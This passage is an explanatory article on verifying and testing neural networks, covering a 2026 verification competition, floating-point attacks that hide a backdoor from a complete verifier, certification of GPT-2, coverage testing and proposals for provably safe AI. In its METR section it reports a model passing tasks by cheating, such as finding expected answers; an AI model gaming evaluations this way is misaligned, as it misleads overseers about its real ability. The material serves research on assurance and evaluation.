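The claim applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. The 1% rate assumes that every pair of readings is equally likely. If one sensor breaks and always reads 0, the score equals the other reading, which exceeds 0.9 in 10% of cases. An attacker who chooses the readings can make the network fail every time. The formula also doesn't apply to inputs selected by a gradient search or a coverage criterion, because those are not independent samples.

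*Conformal prediction* gives a related guarantee without fixing a limit such as 0.9 in advance. The engineer draws n random inputs, computes a number for each, such as the disagreement score, and sorts the results. Call the k-th smallest result s(k). If a new input comes from the same distribution, then:

probability that its score is at most s(k) ≥ k / (n + 1)

This is because the new score is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores. With 99 random pairs and k = 95, the guarantee is 95%. If all pairs of readings are equally likely, s(95) will be about 0.78, so a new pair will usually score no higher than that, although the maximum is 1.

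The 95% is an average over both the new input and the random draw of the 99 pairs, so the limit from one particular draw may not cover 95% of inputs. The share it covers typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points, in either direction. To make a claim about the limit from a single draw, the engineer can set the limit at the largest of the 99 scores. By the 3/n rule, at least 97% of inputs then score no higher, with 95% confidence.

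The number of samples in these formulas doesn't depend on the network's size. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer conformal methods alongside their proofs. NNV's developers say their conformal method works better on large networks and inputs but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

### Wrong and unsupported verdicts

SobolBox, another entrant, goes further and reports properties as proved from sampling. It spreads its samples evenly over the input region, then searches near the inputs that gave the most extreme outputs for even more extreme ones. If it finds no violation in the range of outputs seen, it can answer that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They also lack a conformal guarantee, because the samples are not drawn at random.

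The competition nevertheless counted 204 of SobolBox's guesses as proofs. Of these, 195 were on four benchmarks where other tools decided every instance, and no valid counterexample contradicted SobolBox on those benchmarks. Its guesses were therefore nearly always right, but a user who saw only its answer could not tell whether it was a guess or a proof.

The scoring doesn't discourage such guesses much. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so claiming that a property holds gains points on average if the claim is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless some tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof can therefore earn points if no tool finds one.

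Ladner and colleagues list the answers that the organisers did reject. The list combines wrong results with missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Rejected answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mostly safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Distribution shifts (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
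| SobolBox | 2 | Car images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer explains that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The organisers credited it with no counterexamples, although in many cases it had probably found a real violation. The other twelve tools gave 24,126 accepted answers and 180 rejected ones, so less than 1% of their answers were rejected.

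These totals don't show how many of the rejected answers were false proofs, which matters more than the number of errors. Anyone can catch a bad counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof comes with no input to run, so a user may not discover it until the network fails.

### Testing a verifier

A developer can test a verifier on problems whose answers are known in advance. One such set, the SAT ReLU benchmark, consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems. Its creator, Edoardo Manino, chose 50 problems that have a solution, for which a verifier should find a counterexample, and 50 that have none, for which it should prove the property. Four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) got all 100 right. But each network has only one hidden layer, so the benchmark can't reveal bugs in the code for convolutions or other more complex operations.

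A verifier's own attack is another obstacle to testing it, because if PGD finds the counterexample, the test never reaches the code that produces proofs. *SoundnessBench* therefore proposes networks with *hidden counterexamples*. The developer chooses some inputs and trains the network to give wrong answers on them, but correct and stable answers on most other inputs. Because nearby inputs look safe, a gradient search is unlikely to find the hidden counterexamples. The original collection has 26 networks of various designs, with 206 hidden counterexamples.

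In the 2025 competition, every SoundnessBench property was false, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any claimed proof probably meant a bug in the verifier. A developer who knew this could have avoided such errors by never reporting a proof on that benchmark. The 2026 version seems to contain both true and false properties. Five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties, while the number of counterexamples varied widely:

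| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

SuperSimple found no counterexamples on this benchmark, so the planted inputs did stay hidden from an ordinary attack. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have helped their tool find so many counterexamples, but the tool also received its only penalty there.

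A developer can check a verifier without knowing the correct verdict on any property. ACT compares the limits it computes for a network's values with the values in sample runs. Suppose a verifier computes an upper limit of 0.5 for the output of the sensor network's first hidden unit. The unit outputs 0.8 on the input (0.9, 0.1), so the verifier has a bug, regardless of the property being checked. This check can find incorrect limits in any layer of the network. It can still miss a limit that is only slightly wrong, or wrong only for rare inputs, and ACT itself received ten penalties.

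The rewritten networks in the Relusplitter benchmark could serve as another check, similar to a metamorphic relation. If a verifier proves a property of the original network and refutes it for the rewritten one, or vice versa, one of the answers is wrong.

Such tests are the main evidence for the correctness of Vibecheck, the tool that came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8, and call it "vibe-coded". In the regular track, the organisers rejected none of its answers. It answered all of SAT ReLU correctly, and it never claimed more proofs on a benchmark than α,β-CROWN did.

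This record is better than those of several tools that researchers have spent years developing. It doesn't prove that Vibecheck is sound, since the competition could expose a false proof only if some tool found a counterexample. α,β-CROWN's agreement is also not fully independent, because Vibecheck uses some of the same methods and both programs could share a mistake. Bak also helps organise the competition and proposed several of the benchmarks, though anyone can inspect the published results.

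### Proofs that another program can check

Even extensive tests can miss bugs in a verifier, just as they can miss errors in a network. Alternatively, the verifier can output its proof for a much simpler program to check. The user then has to trust only the checker.

For the two sensors and the property y ≤ 1, such a *proof certificate* could contain the following:

- Assume that y > 1, and split on whether x1 ≥ x2 or x2 ≥ x1.
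- If x1 ≥ x2, the second hidden unit is off, so y = x1 − x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1, which contradicts the assumption.
- If x2 ≥ x1, the first hidden unit is off, so y = x2 − x1. Adding x2 ≤ 1 and −x1 ≤ 0 gives the same contradiction.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input, that each equation follows from the network, and that the additions are correct. These checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split or the constraints to add. In larger proofs, the verifier multiplies each constraint by some number before adding it, and the certificate lists those numbers. *Farkas' lemma*, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable numbers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

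A certificate that a property holds can be very long because it must cover every case into which the verifier split the problem. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the input itself is the certificate, and checking it takes one run of the network.

Developers of Reluplex and NeuralSAT have published work on producing certificates, but the competition still doesn't require them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal and plan to look into using known answers for scoring first. Checking a certificate also can't show whether the property was the right one, or whether the aircraft or car runs the version of the network that was verified.

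### Proofs about exact numbers, networks with rounded ones

The deployed network almost always differs slightly from the one the verifier analyzes. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while computers round the result of nearly every operation to a limited number of digits. The difference is usually tiny, but someone can design a network in which it isn't.

For example, a network might receive a reading x between 0 and 1. Its first layer passes on x and also computes x + 1,000,000,000. The second layer subtracts 1,000,000,000 from that sum, and the third subtracts the result from x. In exact arithmetic the output is always 0, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove that the output never exceeds 0.1.

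In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near a billion are 64 apart. Adding x therefore changes nothing, the second layer returns 0, and the output is x. The proved property fails for every reading above 0.1, which is 90% of them. With 64-bit numbers, the same network would behave almost exactly as proved.

Researchers have published attacks based on this weakness. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found inputs to an ordinary trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues instead built the weakness into the network, which let them add a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger wrong behaviour, that the verifier missed completely. They found that changing the weights very slightly defended against their attack, but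 they expected other attacks of this kind to be possible.

Rounding matters most when whoever supplies the network may want to deceive whoever verifies it. For a network nobody has tampered with, rounding mainly affects properties that hold or fail by a very small margin.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed network, it must also allow for rounding in each of the network's operations. PyRAT's developers say their tool handles rounding soundly when it runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

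*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) takes the more direct approach of verifying the program that runs the network. It evaluates eight general software verifiers on its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 verification problems written in C. The largest network in the benchmark has about 170,000 parameters. The largest in the 2026 neural network competition has 138 million, but proofs about that network don't cover the code that runs it.

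Rounding makes it harder to judge counterexamples too. In 2026 the organisers ended the tolerance on inputs but kept a small one for outputs. They now run the network on each submitted input with one fixed version of standard software, and distinguish two cases:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It also shows that any tool that claimed a proof was wrong.
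- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result can't count against a claimed proof.

For the requirement y ≤ 0.9, a pair of readings with a score of 0.89995 would fall in the second group. Putting it there protects a tool whose calculation rounded differently from the organisers' software, but a few of the refutations in the results may therefore not be violations. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the standard software also rounds, so the verdict on an input very close to the limit can depend on which version of it they chose.

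### Dividing the work for an aircraft

Anyone seeking approval for a safety-critical product has to combine these kinds of evidence into one argument. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a 2023 report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, covers how formal methods could contribute. Collins Aerospace cites the report in describing a benchmark for the verification competition, and argues that assessing a network's correctness and robustness is a crucial step towards showing that the network has no unintended functions.

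The benchmark's three networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, from sensor readings taken over a period of time. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they need it instead of on a fixed schedule. Collins Aerospace specifies three kinds of property:

- *Robustness*: the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 of the input values change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity*: the estimate moves in the right direction when the inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
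- *If-then*: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The first two apply only around particular recorded inputs, so proving them can't show that the estimates are accurate in general. In an argument for the whole product, the work could be divided as follows.

| Claim | Main evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The properties describe what the part needs | Review by engineers, records from real flights | Situations that nobody has recorded |
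| Estimates are accurate on ordinary flights | Tests on flights not used in training | Rare failures, and changes in how airlines use the aircraft |
| Small measurement errors don't upset the estimate | Proofs of robustness | Inputs outside the proved regions |
| The proofs are correct | Certificates, or agreement between different verifiers | Mistakes that the verifiers share |
| The software on the aircraft computes the same function | Tests on the actual hardware, or verification of the code | Hardware faults |

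This division is a reconstruction, not a procedure from ForMuLA. EASA's later guidance, a 2024 concept paper, supports the separation in the last row. In it, EASA distinguishes the trained model from the *inference model*, the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware, and asks developers to verify both.

The proofs in the third row are feasible for networks of this size, which have at most 262,000 parameters. In 2026, seven tools decided all 62 properties in the benchmark, proving 45 and refuting 17. For each refuted property, an engineer would still have to judge whether to improve the network or the property.

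Another benchmark from the same company is less encouraging. Its network takes about 1.2 million input values. Four tools refuted all six of the benchmark's properties, and there is no proof to enter in the third row.

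## How far does either method reach with large language models?

A large language model is a network that predicts text. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 4 × 10^37 possible inputs of just eight tokens.

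Testers can try only a tiny sample of a large language model's possible input texts. Verifiers can cover many texts at once, but only if someone can describe them as a region of numerical inputs.

### How safeNLP turns sentences into regions

The safeNLP benchmark does this for small sentence classifiers. An encoder program turns each rewording of a sentence into 30 numbers, called its *embedding*. The benchmark's regions are boxes drawn around these embeddings, and the classifier must give every point in a box the same class.

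Suppose a classifier has to recognise when people ask whether they are talking to a machine, and its embeddings have two numbers instead of 30. If "Are you a robot?" becomes (0.2, 0.8) and "Are you a machine?" becomes (0.6, 0.4), the box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first number and from 0.4 to 0.8 in the second.

One corner of the box, (0.6, 0.8), combines the first number of one sentence's embedding with the second number of the other's. There may be no sentence with that embedding. A box in 30 dimensions has 2^30 corners, more than a billion.

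The box also leaves out rewordings that matter. If "Is there a human on the other end?" maps to (0.9, 0.3), the proof doesn't cover it. The engineer could enlarge the box to include that point, but the larger box might also contain "Do you sell robots?" at (0.7, 0.5). The property would then require the classifier to treat a shopping question as a question about itself. Researchers call this mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings of sentences the *embedding gap*.

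α,β-CROWN decided every safeNLP property in 2026, so verification is no longer the obstacle for classifiers this small, but it is hard to know what the verdicts mean for real sentences. An engineer could learn more by holding back some rewordings, encoding them and counting how many land inside the right box. The proof would still not cover the encoder, so a spelling mistake could move a sentence out of its box without changing the verdict.

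### Proofs about GPT-2

To verify a language model itself, a verifier has to handle *attention*, the operation that combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average values from the other tokens. Both the weights and the values depend on the input, so the model multiplies quantities that vary over the input region.

Intervals lose too much information here. One alternative is the *zonotope*, which *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), a paper on fairness certificates for language models, defines as the set of all points

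c + β1·g1 + β2·g2 + … + βq·gq

where c is a centre, the g's are fixed directions, and each β can be anything from −1 to 1. For the two sensors, x1 = 0.5 + 0.5β1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5β2. The hidden units then receive a = 0.5β1 − 0.5β2 and b = −0.5β1 + 0.5β2. The verifier can see that a + b is always 0, while intervals only show that it lies between −2 and 2.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a kind of zonotope that can also store equations, such as the rule that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights of three tokens lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.1, 0.4]. These ranges alone would allow the first two tokens to tie at 0.5. But the weights add up to 1, and the first and third total at least 0.6, so the second can be at most 0.4 and the first token always gets the most attention.

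The method was applied to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, roughly the size of the largest network in the 2026 competition. The property holds if the model's top choice for the next token stays the same whenever each number in the prompt's token embeddings changes by at most ε. The table gives the results for 50 prompts, and the last column gives the share of prompts for which an attack found no violation.

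| Largest change ε | Certified | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Each prompt took about 22 seconds, which is fast for a model of this size, but the regions are very small. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest token substitution. By that measure, the original prompt is the only real text in the region, and a single run of the model already gives its answer for that prompt. The certificate adds information only if an attacker can alter the embeddings directly.

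They also tried regions that contain real text, building them from five paraphrases of a sentence for BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the small ones, and the property checked was more modest, that the same token always receives the most attention in the first layer. Depending on the sentences, the property held in 43% to 57% of cases for one of the layer's two attention heads and in 0% to 57% for the other.

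The next-token certificates are also weaker than proofs. The method approximates the whole model by a linear function and estimates a bound on the approximation error by multiplying the largest deviation found on sampled inputs by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified two cases in which an attack then changed the predicted token. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, which removed the two errors but lowered the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%. They found no further errors in 450 checks on the two models. These checks are good evidence that the certificates are usually right, but a sound verifier can't choose its safety factor by trial and error.

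A guaranteed limit on the error is available as a fallback. On a small four-layer model, this limit was at least 75 times as large as the sampled estimate, so it would probably leave most properties of GPT-2 undecided.

Larger models also need more time and memory. For a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, certifying attention in the second layer took about 45 minutes per sample, and the method certified 41% of cases, while 91% survived the attack. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) identifies GPU memory as the practical limit, because standard bound propagation keeps its large matrices on a single processor. The paper adapts two methods used to train large models to divide this work among several processors. This makes room for larger networks but doesn't by itself tighten the bounds.

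### Proofs about one layer at a time

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify parts of language models instead. Researchers often interpret a model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a helper network that reproduces the values at one layer using a small number of active units. Each unit has a label that people can read, such as "workplace culture". A safety auditor might rely on these labels to spot a dangerous request, so it matters whether the helper really matches the model. With H for the values at a layer and S for the helper network, the property is:

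for all H in the region: |H − S(H)| ≤ δ in every coordinate

This is a better target for proof than "the answer is harmless", because both sides of the comparison are explicit calculations.

Their regions are also closer to language than regions that allow a small change to every number. For each token, they include the embeddings of its synonyms and all the points between them. In the two-number example, this gives the straight line from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4) and excludes the box's empty corners. Most points on the line still match no word, and the region depends on the list of synonyms.

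Verifiers can't yet propagate such a region through a whole model, so Ladner and Althoff run sample texts through the model and build a separate region from the values recorded at each layer. Their proof for layer 6 of GPT-2 therefore covers the values between the recorded samples, but may miss values that other combinations of synonyms would produce.

They propose closing this gap by proving that the outputs of each block of layers stay inside the region used for the next block. If this held for every pair of neighbouring blocks, the separate proofs would combine into a proof about the whole model. So far it doesn't hold, because the region they used at layer 6 was about five times too small.

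The results for the helper networks are mixed. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with verification in mind, the proven upper bound on its error fell by about 90%. But for only two or three of the 20 most active labelled units could they prove that the unit stayed in the top 20 throughout the region.

GPT-2 may be partly responsible, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next token in 21% of cases. A property that requires the same next token for all synonyms is therefore false for many prompts, and testing is enough to show this. The property is also wrong to require for some prompts. "The opposite of big is" and "The opposite of large is" should have the same continuation, but "The first letter of big is" and "The first letter of large is" should not.

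### Neuron coverage on language models

Coverage-driven testing needs no region, so it can use real sentences and run on larger models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares seven coverage criteria on models from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA (7 billion). The tasks were four kinds of text classification, plus translation and summarisation. The criteria included neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage and NLC, but not sign-sign coverage, which would have taken too much computation.

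A language model produces a value for each neuron at every token, but the coverage criteria require one value per neuron for the whole text. Ren and colleagues averaged over the tokens, which keeps the calculation manageable but can hide a neuron's reaction to a single token. If a neuron outputs 1 at one token of a 100-token text and 0 at the rest, its average is 0.01, and neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.25 counts it as inactive.

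The first experiment started with 5,000 correctly handled texts and added either 5,000 altered texts that caused errors or 5,000 similarly altered texts that didn't. The two additions raised coverage by nearly the same amount. For models such as LLaMA, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the error-causing texts and by 21.6 points with the harmless ones. Across all criteria, the error-causing texts added only about 0.3 points more than the harmless ones. This agrees with the earlier findings on image classifiers.

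Coverage did better as a measure of variety. A set of different texts usually had higher coverage than a larger set made by lightly altering a few texts (in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks), and a set with two classes usually had higher coverage than an equally large set with one (in 30 of 33). Someone who can label only a few thousand texts could use coverage to choose a varied selection.

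Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. They started from 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered text increased coverage, they kept it to alter again. The table shows how many of 10,000 generated texts changed a classifier's answer.

| Guide | Changed answers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 | Not reported |
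| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 97 s |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 115 s |
| Boundary coverage, upper limits only | 1,801 | 157 s |
| All three | 2,045 | 265 s |

Neuron coverage alone found 15 more than the random search, a difference that could easily be chance. The three criteria together found 29% more with the same number of texts, which is a real improvement. On translation and summarisation, the combined search also lowered a standard measure of text quality by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes, but it took more than two hours.

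We can't tell whether coverage finds more errors per hour than random search, because we don't have a time for the random search. A tester could instead spend the same computing time on more random changes.

The search also counts every changed answer as an error, although changing a tense can change the right answer. For example, one of the tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The man has eaten" follows from "The man ate lunch", but not from "The man will eat lunch".

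### When the test oracle decides the result

For large models, the choice of test oracle can matter more than the choice of tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability to complete long tasks by its *time horizon*. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at over 270 hours if it counts as success.

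The second figure is at least 23 times the first, although the model did the same things in both cases. Suppose, for example, that a model completes 30% of the 20-hour tasks without cheating and passes another 40% by cheating, such as by finding the expected answers. Its success rate on these tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its horizon below 20 hours, and 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above 20 hours.

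METR had warned in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the larger figure mainly shows that the model had exceeded the test's range. The gap between the two figures still shows how much the measurement depends on the postcondition. The postcondition could require that the scoring program accept the result or that the model do the task as intended, and a program can usually check only the first.

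An oracle can also reject correct output. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems that require a model to change existing code, and automated tests decide whether the change is correct. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark has flawed tests. The 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the audited ones for their high failure rate, and flawed tests are one cause of failure. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This can raise their scores, while flawed tests lower them, so it is hard to correct a published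 score for both.

Neither more tests of the same kind nor a proof would fix either problem. Even if a verifier proved that a program passes a flawed test on every input, the program could still be wrong. Someone has to read the failures, as OpenAI did, and also some of the passes, where cheating would show up.

### Could anyone prove an advanced AI system safe?

Some researchers want to apply proofs to AI systems much more capable than GPT-2. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts:

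- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose a language model plans flights for a drone that must not cross a fence. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. A short program can check every plan before take-off and reject any that would bring the drone closer to the fence than its stopping distance. Engineers can verify this program without analysing the language model, because the program rejects unsafe plans regardless of how the model produced them.

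The strongest argument for the proposal is that the language model's size stops mattering, and so does whether it behaves differently when people test it. AI systems could also do much of the proof writing, because a small trusted program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. In 2026, Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to help write their mathematical proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, which then checked them.

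Critics doubt that the world model and the specification can be good enough. If a tailwind reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop, and a plan that leaves 11 m takes it over the fence. The proof was correct, but the world model left out the wind. Engineers can assume weaker braking, which means rejecting some safe plans, or have the drone measure the wind, but only if they have thought of wind. They also have to measure how well the real drone brakes, so the guarantee can't be more reliable than the tests behind the world model.

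The objection is stronger for systems that affect the world through the text people read. A chemistry assistant should not help anyone make a poison, but whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows and what other answers they have collected. A world model would therefore have to include the reader. The engineer could instead forbid all answers about chemistry, which is easier to specify but would make the assistant useless.

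Supporters of formal guarantees can reply that testers also need a model of the world and an idea of harm, and usually leave both unwritten. Writing them down lets other people find omissions, such as a drone model that ignores wind. A guarantee can also be useful even if it covers only one machine or allows a small probability of failure. But a guarantee for a drone doesn't make a general assistant safe, and critics are mainly concerned with general systems.

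The verification results from 2025 and 2026 partly support each side. They favour the critics' view of general assistants, at least for now, because none of the language proofs described here has a postcondition about harm, and the competition's proofs about controlled systems relied on strong simplifications. But the slow progress on GPT-2 is weak evidence against the drone design, because it doesn't require anyone to verify the language model.

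The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many dangerous tasks are like the drone's. Engineers could investigate this one task at a time by asking people who didn't build the task's world model to look for accidents it leaves out.
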